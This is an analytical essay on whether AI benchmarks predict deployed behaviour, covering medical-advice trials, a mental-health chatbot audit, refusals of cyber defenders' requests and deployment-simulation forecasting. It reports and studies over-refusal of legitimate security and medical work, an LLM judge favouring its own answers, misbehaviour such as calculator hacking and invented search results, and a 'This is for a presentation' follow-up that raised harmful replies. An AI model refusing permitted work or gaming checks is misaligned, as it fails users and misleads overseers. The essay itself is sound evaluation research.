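Researchers at Oxford ran a preregistered randomized trial to find out what people do with a chatbot's advice. Its lead author, Andrew Bean, also led the review of 445 benchmarks. Doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a young man who develops a severe headache on a night out. The 1,298 UK participants had to say what might be wrong and what to do about it, from looking after themselves at home to calling an ambulance. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used whatever they normally would, mostly search engines.

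Nature Asia's *LLMs may not improve public medical decision-making* (2026), a press release from the journal's publisher, reports that the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose a correct action in 56.3% when researchers gave them the scenarios directly. Participants using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose a correct action in at most 44.2%.

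The control group did no worse at choosing an action and did better at naming a relevant condition (47.0%). VentureBeat's *Just add humans*, a report on an earlier version of the paper, describes the control group as 76% more likely to name a relevant condition. The percentages it quotes imply about 36%, so the 76% probably comes from a ratio of odds rather than of probabilities.

The researchers also tried replacing the participants with a language model. They told it to play a patient, put the scenario into simple language, keep its messages short and avoid using medical knowledge. These simulated users named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases. The comparison below shows how well the two cheaper tests predicted how often people would fail to name a relevant condition.

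| | Named a relevant condition | Failed to | Factor error for failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 94.9% | 5.1% | at least 12.8 |
| Simulated user with a model | 60.7% | 39.3% | at least 1.7 |
| Participant with a model | at most 34.5% | at least 65.5% | |

Simulated users were much the better predictor, though still too optimistic. (The factor error depends on which outcome one counts. For successes instead of failures, it is about 2.8 for the model alone and 1.8 for simulated users.)

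Much of the useful information got lost before or after the model's reply. GPT-4o mentioned a relevant condition in 65.7% of conversations, but many of the participants who saw the right answer gave a different one. *New study warns of risks in AI chatbots giving medical advice* (University of Oxford, 2026) reports that the models often mixed good information with bad, and that users struggled to tell them apart. Testing a model alone doesn't measure whether it can convince a user.

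One participant with a gallstone scenario told Command R+ about severe stomach pains after a takeaway, but not where the pain was or how often it came. The model suggested indigestion, and the participant agreed. Science News' *Real-world medical questions stump AI chatbots* describes two people who were given a scenario of bleeding around the brain. Both told GPT-4o about a headache, a stiff neck and sensitivity to light. The one who reported having "suddenly developed the worst headache ever" was correctly told to seek help immediately. The one who reported a "terrible headache" was told that it might be a migraine and that a dark, quiet room would help.

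The participant who wrote "terrible" left out "suddenly", which the other message included. Sudden onset is an important sign of this kind of bleeding, so the messages differed in the symptoms they reported as well as in tone. The difference in advice therefore shouldn't be attributed just to the word "terrible", although experiments on patient messages have found that rewording alone can change a model's advice.

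The participants were not ill, and they typed their messages for a study, so their prompts weren't naturalistic either. The results could have looked better than they would for patients, because participants had a doctor's complete description to work from, or worse, because patients can feel their own symptoms. The models were the best available in late 2024. A newer one that asked more questions might do much better with the same people, but it would take another trial to find out.

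The trial's advantage over any log is its control group. People who choose to ask a chatbot about their symptoms probably differ from those who don't, so researchers can't tell from a log how the users would have done without it. Random assignment lets them estimate this, at least for people like the trial's participants.

### An audit of 20,000 conversations

Ash is a chatbot for mental health support made by Slingshot AI. In *Beyond Simulations*, Stamatis, Meyerhoff and colleagues (2026) ran Ash on four published sets of test prompts and then audited 20,000 of its conversations with users. Four of the six authors work for Slingshot AI, which has also helped fund a fifth author's research. The conversations are too sensitive to publish, so outsiders can't check the audit.

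One of the test sets has 30 prompts about self-harm, eating disorders and drugs, written by the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group. Stamatis and colleagues ran each prompt 100 times, and an LLM judge found harmful content in 6.2% of Ash's replies, compared with 42.7% of GPT-5.2's. On the ten self-harm prompts, Ash's rate was 0.4%, but it rose to 10% when a follow-up message added "This is for a presentation".

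Another set has 30 questions about suicide, which clinicians had graded from very low to very high risk. The researchers measured how often each model answered directly, which was 11% of the time for Ash and 60% for GPT-5.2. Much of this difference came from harmless questions. One asks whether red flag laws, which let courts take guns from people who might hurt someone with them, reduce the risk of suicide. GPT-5.2 answered it in every run and Ash in 9% of runs. Stamatis and colleagues acknowledge that directness isn't a safety measure by itself. Treating a low rate as safe would reward Ash for what looks a lot like over-refusal.

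The researchers tested Ash's language model without the rest of the product. In the live app, a separate classifier scans users' messages for signs of suicide risk or self-injury. When it detects one, the app shows a banner with crisis resources, such as a helpline. A user at risk can get these resources from the banner, the model's reply or both.

The audit looked for conversations in which a user at risk did not get crisis resources, either through the classifier or in Ash's replies. The researchers drew 10,000 conversations from September 2025 and 10,000 from December, all from users who had agreed to share their data. An LLM judge checked each conversation four times for suicidal thoughts or self-injury. When the judge flagged a conversation that the classifier had not, two psychologists decided whether the risk was real and, if so, whether Ash had offered crisis resources in its replies.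 A third psychologist settled any disagreement.

In September, a conversation went to the psychologists if the judge flagged it in at least one of four readings. This produced more false alarms than they could keep up with, so in December the researchers required three flags. The December audit could therefore have missed conversations with signs of risk so subtle that the judge flagged them only once or twice.

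The judge flagged 800 conversations in total. The psychologists confirmed 80 in which the risk was real and the classifier had missed it. Ash's own replies included crisis resources in 77 of these. Both the classifier and Ash failed in the other three, which were all about self-injury rather than suicide.

| Three failures out of | Rate | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| 20,000 conversations | 0.015% | How often a conversation of any kind contains a failure that the audit can find |
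| 800 conversations that the judge flagged | 0.38% | How often a flag from the judge leads to a confirmed failure |
| 80 confirmed cases that the classifier missed | 3.75% | How often Ash's replies also fail when the classifier has failed |

All three rates are correct, and the highest is 250 times the lowest. Stamatis and colleagues emphasize 0.38% most. But the later version of their paper defines its main measure as a share of the cases that psychologists confirmed, and by that definition the rate would be 3.75%.

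None of the three numbers is the chance that a user at risk will get no crisis resources. To calculate that, the researchers would need the total number of conversations involving risk, including those the classifier caught and those both the classifier and the judge missed.

### What the random check adds

Stamatis and colleagues checked for failures the judge had missed by giving clinicians 600 conversations drawn at random from the 20,000. The clinicians, who didn't know what the judge or the classifier had found, found no failures. By the rule of three, this puts the failure rate across all conversations below 0.5%, with 95% confidence.

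This limit is less reassuring than it sounds, because a 0.5% failure rate would mean 100 failures in 20,000 conversations, and the audit had found three. Only six of the 600 conversations involved any risk, so the check tested the safeguards six times. A product that failed 39% of users at risk would still have a 5% chance of passing, since (1 − 0.39)⁶ ≈ 0.05.

The check gives a rough idea of how common risk is. Six in 600 conversations involved risk, which suggests about 200 in the whole sample. The three known failures would then be about 1.5% of those. But with so few cases, the true number of conversations involving risk could easily be anywhere from 75 to 430. The 1.5% figure also leaves out any failures the judge didn't flag.

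To show that the failure rate for users at risk is below 1%, evaluators would need about 300 conversations involving risk with no failures. If one conversation in 100 involves risk, clinicians would have to read about 30,000 random conversations to find that many. It would be more practical to read a larger share of the conversations that look risky and a smaller share of the rest, then weight the results to correct for the uneven sampling.

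### Why the benchmark and audit rates can't be subtracted

The abstract of an early version of the paper claims that failure rates on the test sets for suicide and self-injury were "far higher than in real-world deployment". The later version's abstract drops this claim, which was the right decision because the tests and the audit counted different things.

A failure on the benchmarks was a harmful or direct answer to a risky prompt, while a failure in the audit was a missing offer of crisis resources. A reply that described a method of self-harm and then gave a helpline number would therefore fail the benchmarks but pass the audit. The benchmark rates also cover only replies to risky prompts, whereas most conversations in the audit involved no risk. In addition, the benchmarks left out the classifier and the banner.

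None of the comparisons below is meaningful, but this study reports so many rates that someone could use it to support almost any view of benchmarks. Ash's 0.4% on the self-harm prompts is nearly identical to the audit's 0.38%, which would make the benchmark look like an excellent predictor. Ash's 11.27% for direct answers about suicide is 30 times the audit's 0.38%, which would make that benchmark look far too pessimistic. If the audit's rate is instead taken as 3.75%, the 0.4% would look too optimistic by a factor of nine.

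For a fair comparison, researchers would need to send the benchmark prompts through the complete product and count how often a user got no crisis resources. They could then compare that rate with the rate for real users at risk, once they had a decent estimate of how many such users there were.

The audit also can't detect excessive caution, because a product that put the banner in every conversation would have no failures by this measure.

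### Tests built from clinicians' own questions

Professionals' questions are harder to get, because companies seldom release them. According to *InclusionMed* (2026), HealthBench Professional has 525 cases in which a model must write the next reply in a conversation between a clinician and a model. *First, do NOHARM* (2025) starts from 4,356 electronic consultations at Stanford, in which primary care physicians asked specialists about their patients. Physicians picked 149 candidates and rewrote them to protect patients' identities, and specialists approved 100 for the benchmark. Those questions came from real work, but the doctors wrote them for colleagues, and people may write quite differently to a chatbot.

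*Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (Feng, Patel and colleagues, 2026) is the best test of this kind so far. It uses 620 questions that American physicians typed into OpenEvidence, an AI tool for clinicians, during one week in June 2026. A model lightly reworded them to protect privacy. Many are as short as a search query, with no patient described and no reason given for asking, such as "Management of pelvic inflammatory disease".

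In a survey, 149 physicians compared pairs of answers to questions in their own specialty without knowing which system wrote which answer. The systems were OpenEvidence, GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Some questions came from HealthBench, an older benchmark whose questions did not come from clinical practice, so the study could compare these with the other questions using the same systems and similar graders. The accuracy figures below are the percentage of comparisons a system won minus the percentage it lost.

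| System | Physicians' questions | HealthBench questions |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEvidence | +24.7 | +14.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | −1.5 | −9.1 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | −2.1 | −2.9 |
| GPT-5.5 | −21.1 | −8.0 |

The same model came first on HealthBench, though by a smaller margin. HealthBench was less useful for telling the other models apart. GPT-5.5 was clearly the weakest on the physicians' questions but scored about the same as Claude on HealthBench. With only 187 HealthBench questions, some of these differences could be due to chance.

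One reason for caution is that OpenEvidence, the winner, also supplied the questions, ran the survey and paid the participants. Just over half of the participants already had OpenEvidence accounts, and only 1.2% of the physicians the company contacted completed the survey. However, none of the authors works for the company, the statistician analyzed the results without knowing which system was which, and physicians without accounts also preferred OpenEvidence.

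The source of the questions may matter more. Physicians probably take to OpenEvidence the kinds of questions it answers well. Feng and colleagues discuss another recent study that found the opposite, that general-purpose models beat specialized tools, including OpenEvidence. Its questions came from a version of ChatGPT that an institution provided for its staff. In both studies, the kind of tool that had supplied the questions performed better. The studies also differed in their graders and scoring, so the source of the questions may not explain the opposite results. Still, one test can't represent all real questions from clinicians.

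Feng and colleagues also had the three general-purpose models judge the same pairs of answers. The models generally agreed with the physicians about which system was best but often disagreed about the rest, and GPT-5.5 strongly favored its own answers. This is another reason for human experts to check results that rest entirely on an LLM judge, such as those of Kempermann and colleagues.

Even this test doesn't fully represent how clinicians use a chatbot. It left out follow-up messages and tasks such as writing notes, and the rewording may have removed typos and shorthand. Like the judge who saw no profile, the graders didn't know the patient the question was about.

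It also measured which answer physicians preferred, not whether a model refused, and few of the published examples would give a model a reason to refuse. But the questions are public, so anyone could run them on a model and count the refusals. If a model refused none of the 620, the rule of three would put its refusal rate below about 0.5% for opening questions like these. That result would be weak evidence of how often the model refuses rarer questions that sound dangerous out of context, such as how much of a sedative would stop a patient's breathing.

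## Refusals of real requests from security defenders during a live competition

Security defenders ask for many things that attackers also want, so their requests are a better place to look for over-refusal than physicians' questions. The closest study of such requests under time pressure is *Defensive Refusal Bias*, which Campbell and colleagues at Scale AI published in March 2026. Scale AI supplies AI developers with training data and evaluations.

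The study's prompts come from the National Collegiate Cyber Defense Competition, in which student "blue teams" protect computer networks from a "red team" of security professionals. *University of California, Irvine wins Alamo Cup* (2025), an announcement from the host university, UTSA, describes a three-day final in which ten teams defended a fictional company's network. Alex Levinson, a red team leader and co-author of the study, explains in The Star's *AI and humans battle it out in a cybersecurity showdown* (2026) that teams lose points whenever the attackers steal data.

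The study covers 2,390 conversations, each with one prompt and one reply. Three models from 2024 wrote the replies: Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 70B. Because every prompt came from a sanctioned exercise, Campbell and colleagues treat every refusal as wrong. Much newer models are now in use, so the rates below are historical.

| Prompts | Refused |
|---|---|
| All | 12.2% |
| Answered by Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 19.5% |
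| Answered by GPT-4o | 10.2% |
| Answered by Llama 3.3 70B | 6.6% |
| With a security-sensitive word | 30.5% |
| Without one | 11.2% |
| With a statement of authorization | 21.8% |
| Without one | 11.6% |
| System hardening | 43.8% |
| Malware analysis | 34.3% |
| Vulnerability assessment | 22.7% |
| Incident response | 18.9% |
| Log analysis | 0% |

Requests for help with system hardening had the highest refusal rate, 43.8%, which is surprising because hardening means changing a system's settings to make it more difficult to break into. The paper gives no counts for the tasks, so this could be as few as 7 refusals out of 16 prompts. The task labels are also rough, because a program assigned each prompt to the first task whose keywords it contained, starting with malware analysis and ending with log analysis. A request to search the logs for a virus therefore counted as malware analysis.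 The log category kept only requests that didn't mention malware, incidents, passwords or firewalls, which probably explains part of its 0% refusal rate.

Claude refused three times as often as Llama, but neither the paper nor its appendices explain how prompts were divided among the models. An even split would give an overall refusal rate of 12.1%, so each model may have received about 800 prompts. The comparison is fair if all three received the same prompts. If students chose the model, some may have sent their harder requests to Claude, or retried a refused request with another model.

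### What counted as a refusal

Campbell and colleagues identified refusals by searching the replies for set phrases. Some, such as "I can't help", are unmistakable, but others could easily appear in a helpful answer. Any reply containing "potentially malicious" or "could be used for" counted as a refusal, even if it went on to explain how to remove the potentially malicious file. Such phrases are probably more common in answers about malware and exploits than in answers about firewall rules, so counting them as refusals would exaggerate the differences in refusal rates between tasks and between prompts with and without alarming words.

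The researchers' check of 200 replies allows a rough correction. The phrase search flagged half of these replies as refusals but only 12.2% of the whole dataset, so the sample can't have been drawn purely at random. The researchers probably selected 100 flagged and 100 unflagged replies. The published agreement figures imply that human annotators rejected about 35 of the flagged refusals and found about 5 that the search missed.

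The paper concludes that its rates are upper bounds, because the search flagged more refusals than the annotators did. But the full dataset has seven times as many unflagged replies as flagged ones, so missed refusals count for more there than in the check. If the 200 replies are typical of their groups, the true rate is about

0.65 × 12.2% + 0.05 × 87.8% ≈ 12.3%

This is almost exactly the published figure, but it rests on only five missed refusals, so anything from about 9% to 18% is plausible. The overall rate may therefore be about right, even though a third of the replies counted as refusals weren't. The errors may not cancel out within each task or model.

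It is also unclear whether the 12.2% includes vague answers. The paper says it does, but *AI Safety as Denial-of-Service for Defenders* (Campbell, 2026), a post on the company's site, describes the 12.2% as outright refusals and vague answers as additional. The post is probably closer to what the researchers measured, because none of the published search phrases would catch an answer that was merely vague.

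### How much the alarming words explain

The paper calls security-sensitive vocabulary the dominant predictor of refusal. The researchers looked for 11 terms, including "exploit", "payload", "shell" and "bypass", and the models refused prompts containing at least one of them 2.72 times as often as the rest. However, the overall refusal rate is only slightly higher than the rate for prompts without these words, which means that few prompts can have contained them. If p is the share that did,

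30.5p + 11.2(1 − p) = 12.2

and p is about 0.05. In whole numbers, the best fit is 118 prompts with 36 refusals, which leaves 255 refusals among the other 2,272 prompts. Only one refusal in eight involved any of the words. If the models had refused those 118 prompts at the same rate as the others, there would have been about 23 fewer refusals out of 291.

This helps explain a result that seems to contradict the first one. Campbell and colleagues trained classifiers to predict refusals and scored them by AUC, which is the probability that a classifier gives a randomly chosen refused prompt a higher score than a randomly chosen answered one. Random guessing scores 0.5. A classifier whose only input was whether a prompt contained the listed words or a statement of authorization scored 0.572. A classifier that used embeddings, which are lists of numbers representing a text's meaning, scored 0.827.

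Seven out of eight refused prompts contained none of the words, and a classifier that uses only the words can't distinguish those from answered prompts that also lack them. Its AUC could not have exceeded 0.56 even if no answered prompt had contained the words. The low score therefore doesn't show that the words have little effect on the prompts that contain them.

The researchers infer from the high score that the models refuse prompts because their meaning is close to that of harmful content, not because they contain particular words. But embeddings also reflect vocabulary, and the list of 11 words left out many that might trigger a refusal, such as "malware", "hack" and "password". A fairer comparison would be with a classifier that used every word in the prompt. Repetition could also have raised the embedding score. If students sent near-identical prompts, or if the same prompt went to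 more than one model, the classifier could have been tested on prompts much like the refused ones in its training data.

The prompts without the 11 words were all the remaining prompts, on many subjects, although the paper calls them "semantically equivalent" to the prompts with the words. A prompt containing "exploit" may ask for something more dangerous than a prompt about firewall settings, and the models may have refused it for that reason. An appendix describes removing the words from refused prompts to show that the words cause refusals, but the instructions printed there are for removing statements of authorization, and they direct the rewriting model to keep any offensive terms. The paper reports no refusal rate for prompts with the words removed.

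### Whether it hurts to say that the work is authorized

Prompts with a phrase such as "I'm on the blue team" were refused 21.8% of the time, compared with 11.6% for the others. By the same arithmetic as before, about 130 prompts had such a phrase. People may be more likely to explain themselves when they know a request sounds bad, which would produce a difference even if the models ignored the explanation. Some of these prompts may not have mentioned authorization at all. The search terms included "pentest" (short for penetration test, an authorized attack) and "defender", which is also the name of the antivirus program built into Windows.

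The rewording experiment is better evidence because it compares versions of the same requests. After a language model removed the statements of authorization, the refusal rate fell from 21.8% to 13.7%. But both the paper and Campbell's post describe the reworded prompts as ones that the models had refused. If the researchers resubmitted only those, the rate could only go down, and the drop means that about 37% of them got an answer on the second try. Some of that drop would probably have happened without any rewording, because a model may answer a prompt that it refused the first time. Resubmitting the original prompts as well would have shown how much of the drop was due to chance.

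The models refused 50.0% of prompts with both an alarming word and a statement of authorization, the highest rate in the paper, compared with 28.7% of prompts with an alarming word alone. The published rates imply that this was 5 refusals out of 10 prompts. Ten prompts drawn at random from the 118 would include five or more refusals about 15% of the time, so this is weak evidence that prompts with the combination are especially likely to be refused.

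A later experiment, *CyberDualEval* (Saebo, Piccoli and colleagues, 2026), isolates the effect better by giving five models the same 50 security tasks with and without an opening that explained the purpose, such as testing a fix for the writer's own company. Three models hardly changed. Claude Opus 5.5 helped with 53.4% of the low-risk requests without an opening and 37.0% to 50.7% with one, and it helped least often when the opening described a student's lab assignment. GPT-5.6 Terra helped with more high-risk requests when they included an opening.

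Each request ran only once, so the smaller changes could be due to chance, and no model was given an irrelevant opening for comparison. Still, the results suggest that the effect of explaining a purpose depends on the model, so a lesson defenders learned from the 2024 models, such as never mentioning the blue team, may not apply to current ones.

### Pressure without a comparison group

The competition prompts can't show how time pressure changes requests or refusals, because there are no prompts from the same students when they weren't under time pressure. Some of the prompts may not have come from students under attack. One student asked for a program to try default passwords "for a cybersecurity competition try-out", which reads more like preparation for a practice exercise.

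The researchers labeled prompts by whether they concerned an incident in progress. Campbell reports that models seemed somewhat more willing to help when something was already broken or compromised, but gives no figures. The above-average refusal rate for incident response, 18.9%, suggests the opposite. The researchers also planned to compare each team's refusal rate with its competition score, which might have indicated whether refusals did any harm, but the paper does not report the result.

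These gaps limit what the study can explain, but it has the advantage over a benchmark that nobody wrote the requests to provoke a refusal. The models still appear to have refused roughly one in eight. In 2025, this was much better evidence of whether student defenders would often run into refusals than a list of invented questions about killing Python processes.

### Published scores for the same models

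Campbell and colleagues did not run a synthetic benchmark alongside the competition prompts, so their results can only be compared with scores from other studies. Anthropic's *Claude 3.5 Sonnet Model Card Addendum* gives an XSTest result for the same June 2024 version of Claude. *FalseReject* (2025), a study of over-refusal, reports results on XSTest and on 1,000 randomly chosen prompts from OR-Bench. Cui and colleagues report results on OR-Bench's hard subset.

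| Refusal rate | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | GPT-4o | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Competition prompts | 19.5% | 10.2% | 6.6% |
| XSTest, Anthropic's run | 1.7% | – | – |
| XSTest, independent run | 13.2% | – | 15.6% |
| OR-Bench, random 1,000 | 8.5% | – | 4.3% |
| OR-Bench, hard subset | 43.8% | 6.7% or 13.0% | – |

The two GPT-4o figures are for two versions of the model, and the competition study doesn't say which one it used.

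Claude's refusal rate in the competition was 19.5%, which is 11.5 times the XSTest rate Anthropic reported (1.7%) and 1.5 times the independent one (13.2%). The two XSTest rates differ by a factor of almost eight, although both tests used the same questions. The testers may have used different settings or versions, or treated partial refusals differently. The gap between 1.7% and 19.5% can't be attributed to synthetic wording, because the same synthetic questions gave 13.2% in the independent test.

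OR-Bench's hard subset overestimates Claude's refusal rate in the competition by a factor of 2.2, while the random OR-Bench prompts underestimate it by a factor of 2.3. Some overestimate from the hard subset is unsurprising, because Cui and colleagues built it from prompts that several leading models had refused, and they recommend the full set as a guide to normal use.

OR-Bench does better at ranking models. It correctly puts Claude's refusal rate above Llama's on its random prompts and above GPT-4o's on its hard subset. XSTest ranks Claude and Llama in the wrong order, but they differ by only 6 questions out of 250. In *Cybench* (2024), a set of problems from hacking contests, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus were the only models that refused on ethical grounds. These comparisons cover only two or three models at a time, so a few correct rankings could easily be luck.

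All of these scores also mix the effects of wording and subject, because most XSTest and OR-Bench prompts are not about computer security. The closest match in subject is *CyberSecEval 2* (2024), which includes harmless security requests written to sound malicious. Several models refused fewer than 15% of them, while Code Llama 70B refused 70%. But *Refusal Evaluation in Coding LLMs and Code Agents* (2026) lists the models originally tested on CyberSecEval 2 as GPT-4, Mistral, Llama 3 70B and Code Llama, which include none of the three from the competition. The obvious next experiment would be to run the CyberSecEval 2 and competition prompts on the same models and label refusals with the same method.

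In its addendum, Anthropic compares synthetic and real prompts more cleanly, though not in security work. It tested four of its models on XSTest and on WildChat prompts labelled non-toxic.

| Wrong refusals | XSTest | WildChat, non-toxic |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.7% | 11.0% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 8.3% | 11.9% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 33.1% | 6.6% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 36.6% | 8.8% |

The two models that refused about a third of the XSTest questions refused the fewest real prompts from WildChat. The rank correlation across the four models is −0.6, so anyone who used XSTest to choose the one that refuses WildChat's users least would have chosen badly. Four models are too few to establish a pattern, and Anthropic doesn't explain how it picked the WildChat prompts. They were probably difficult ones, because a refusal rate near 10% is far too high for a random draw of harmless chats. Even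 so, this is direct evidence that a large improvement on a synthetic test need not carry over to real prompts.

### When a filter refuses instead of the model

Since 2024, many refusals in security work have shifted from the model to separate filters that the provider runs alongside it. Saebo and colleagues recorded 5,614 refusals from seven closed models, which users can reach only through the provider. Of these refusals, 99.5% came from a provider's filter or an automatic switch to another model. Testing the models without their filters would have missed almost all of them.

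Their benchmark has 430 tasks built on known software vulnerabilities. Each has three requests: find and explain a flaw, write a proof of concept (a minimal demonstration that the flaw exists), and write an exploit that uses the flaw to do damage. Three security experts rated how close each proof of concept would bring an attacker to a working weapon. The researchers counted all 430 explanations and the 157 least dangerous proofs of concept as safe. Five of the seven closed models refused every risky request, but also refused 28% to 62% of the safe ones.

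These rates depend heavily on which requests the researchers thought a model should answer. GPT-6 Astra has the lowest rate, and it is as high as 28% only because the model refused every request for a proof of concept. It refused only 5 of the 430 requests for explanations, so a company that considered all proofs of concept too dangerous would put the model's over-refusal rate at about 1%. Opus 5.5 has the highest rate and also refused about half of the requests for explanations. But nearly all of its refusals were switches to an older model, Opus 5, and the researchers stopped the run at that point, so a real user might still have got an answer.

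The prompts are synthetic, although the vulnerabilities are real. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes a case with real defenders. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. The company's staff first tried to analyze the attack with leading commercial models, but the providers' safeguards blocked their requests, which contained large volumes of the attackers' commands and code. The staff switched to GLM-5.2, a Chinese model that they could run on their own computers. Running it there also kept the stolen passwords in the data from leaving the company. Fortune (2026) identified the models that had refused much of the work as Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

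Benchmarks can easily miss this kind of failure because few test writers would think to paste in thousands of lines of a real attack. But this is a single case, and neither account includes the number of requests the safeguards blocked. Complaints have a similar limitation. SC Media's *Anthropic’s Opus 4.7 safeguards reportedly hinder legitimate use, sparking user complaints* describes a surge in false positives (harmless requests that were blocked) but does not include the number of requests that got through.

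Providers could measure false positives on live traffic by having experts review a random sample of blocked requests. But even if a filter blocked half of the requests from people responding to break-ins, the false positive rate across all messages could be tiny, because such requests are rare on a general service. A security team would need the rate for defenders' messages alone, and the provider would have to identify the defenders to measure it.

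### Access for verified defenders

Providers have begun to identify defenders in advance. OpenAI's *Introducing Trusted Access for Cyber* (2026) announced a program for this in February. Help Net Security's *OpenAI expands its cyber defense program with GPT-5.4-Cyber for vetted researchers* reports that OpenAI extended the program to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams and introduced a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse fewer security requests. By May, OpenAI offered three levels of access. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a request for a proof-of-concept exploit for a published vulnerability. An ordinary account gets a warning or a refusal, while a verified defender using the same model gets working code. Only customers with the third level, GPT-5.5-Cyber, get help trying the exploit on a live target.

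Anthropic's equivalent, the Cyber Verification Program, went from one level of access to three in October 2026 and is not available on the free plan. Anthropic says customers outside the program can still review code, sort through security alerts and look for vulnerabilities in their own software, but the filters may interrupt malware analysis. Malware analysis had the second-highest refusal rate of any task in the competition.

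Under these programs, the same prompt sent to the same model can now get different answers depending on the account, so a benchmark run from an ordinary account is weak evidence of how often the model refuses verified security staff. Testers could run each prompt at every access level and report the refusal rates separately. OpenAI's examples show that responses differ by access level, but a few selected examples can't establish how often verified defenders are still refused.

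With verification, a hurried defender also has less need to explain the request, because the account already carries evidence of who is asking. But OpenAI still blocks credential theft for verified defenders, and a filter could mistake the hospital analyst's question about copying passwords from memory for an attempt at theft. An analyst whose employer had never applied to a verification program would also have to apply during the break-in or manage with an ordinary account.

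## Replaying production conversations to forecast a new model's behavior

A developer can forecast how its next model will behave by giving that model conversations that users had with the current one. Williams and colleagues tested this method, called deployment simulation, on OpenAI's GPT-5 series. It is closer to Brunswik's representative design than any benchmark discussed so far, because the test situations are a random sample of real use, though OpenAI excludes some traffic.

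### From an old conversation to a forecast

Suppose a developer is about to replace model Y with a candidate, model X. The developer draws user messages at random from recent conversations with Y. For each message, the developer keeps the conversation prefix, which is everything up to and including that message, and deletes the rest. X then writes its own reply. If an administrator spent ten messages describing a break-in before asking how to kill the attacker's process, X's input includes all ten, along with Y's earlier answers.

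An automated audit then searches X's replies for kinds of misbehavior that nobody has listed yet. The developer adds any new ones to the list, writes instructions for an LLM judge to detect each kind, and freezes the instructions. The forecast is the share of X's replies that the judge flags. After release, the same judge labels a sample of X's real replies, and the developer compares the share it flags with the forecast.

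Williams and colleagues write X → Y for a replay in which X answers prefixes from Y's traffic. For a category of misbehavior c, r_c(X → Y) is the rate in the replay and r_c(X) is the rate once X is in use. The method assumes that

r_c(X → Y) ≈ r_c(X)

The replay forecast 25.1 cases of hateful content per 100,000 replies from GPT-5.4, which replaced GPT-5.2. The rate in production was 39.0, about 1.6 times the forecast.

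This comparison tests the forecast but not the judge. A judge that missed half of all harassment would do so both before and after release, so the forecast could match the measured rate perfectly even though both were half the true rate.

X also writes only one reply per conversation. A real user might reword a refused request, or lead the model step by step toward something dangerous. In preliminary experiments, simulating several turns didn't meaningfully improve estimates of misbehavior. Follow-up messages could matter more for estimating refusals, since users often explain their requests only after the model has refused.

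### Three hypotheses and two corrections

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 each were with GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. An LLM judge checked them for 20 categories of misbehavior. Eleven were disallowed content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine were misaligned behavior, such as inventing the result of a web search. Three of the four models replaced an earlier one in the series, so one forecast per category for each of the three gives 60 forecasts. The researchers made the 20 forecasts for GPT-5.4 without seeing the outcomes, and made the other 40 retrospectively.

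They preregistered three hypotheses about GPT-5.4, which means that they filed them publicly in advance:

- H1: replay would forecast rates better than assuming that each rate would stay where it was with GPT-5.2.
- H2: replay would forecast rates better than OpenAI's Challenging Prompts test.
- H3: no new type of misaligned behavior would appear in ChatGPT at a rate of about 3 per 100,000 replies or more.

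The forecasts changed twice after the first filing on March 6, 2026. Once GPT-5.4 was out, the researchers made the replay more realistic and filed new forecasts on April 20, the day before anyone on the team looked at the outcomes. They then found two mistakes, both of which had favored replay. One had made the Challenging Prompts forecasts worse than they should have been. The other was a copying error that gave GPT-5.2's rate of fabricated facts as 74 per 100,000 instead of 267.7, which made the no-change assumption look worse.

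| Version of the forecasts | H1: replay against no change | H2: replay against Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|
| March 6, before release | p = 0.64 | p = 0.13 |
| April 20, before seeing outcomes | p = 0.20 | p = 0.006 |
| Final, with mistakes corrected | p = 0.66 | p = 0.047 |

The final analysis therefore doesn't support H1. It gives some support to H2, but Williams and colleagues say this result shouldn't count as confirmatory because they made the corrections after seeing the outcomes.

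The audit of GPT-5.4's production conversations found no new type of misaligned behavior, as H3 predicted. This conclusion assumes that the audit would detect any such behavior that occurred at least ten times in 700,000 conversations. H3 is also mainly a claim about GPT-5.4, so the result is weak evidence of how well replay discovers problems. The only direct evidence of that is the retrospective discovery of calculator hacking in GPT-5.1. This is encouraging, but calculator hacking was fairly common, and a rarer problem would be harder to find.

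### Predicting rises and falls

A developer deciding on a release may care most about which problems will get worse. Nine of the disallowed-content categories have a Challenging Prompts test, so the two methods can be compared on 27 changes, one per category in each of three releases. Williams and colleagues emphasize the 13 in which the production rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. In the table, production and replay rates are per 100,000 replies, and the last column shows the percentage of Challenging Prompts that produced unsafe responses. Each cell gives the old model's rate, then the new model's.

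| New model and category | Production | Replay | Challenging Prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.1** | | | |
| Extremism | 0.1 → 2.0 | 0.7 → 1.3 | 0 → 0 (tie) |
| Sexual content involving minors | 2.4 → 9.4 | 3.0 → 4.6 | 0.9 → 8.7 |
| Hate | 11.4 → 38.0 | 12.2 → 20.2 | 11.7 → 15.9 |
| Harassment | 32.0 → 70.4 | 27.5 → 38.6 | 24.1 → 29.4 |
| Help with violent crime | 35.2 → 19.7 | 26.1 → 14.3 | 1.8 → 4.1 (wrong) |
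| **GPT-5.2** | | | |
| Extremism | 2.0 → 0.8 | 1.9 → 1.3 | 0 → 0 (tie) |
| Hate | 38.0 → 17.8 | 37.9 → 27.6 | 15.9 → 2.1 |
| Help with non-violent crime | 23.6 → 13.2 | 30.4 → 22.3 | 16.3 → 7.7 |
| Sexual content | 53.0 → 88.7 | 56.2 → 37.8 (wrong) | 6.6 → 3.9 (wrong) |
| **GPT-5.4** | | | |
| Extremism | 0.8 → 4.6 | 0.8 → 1.3 | 0 → 0 (tie) |
| Hate | 17.8 → 39.0 | 14.3 → 25.1 | 2.1 → 5.7 |
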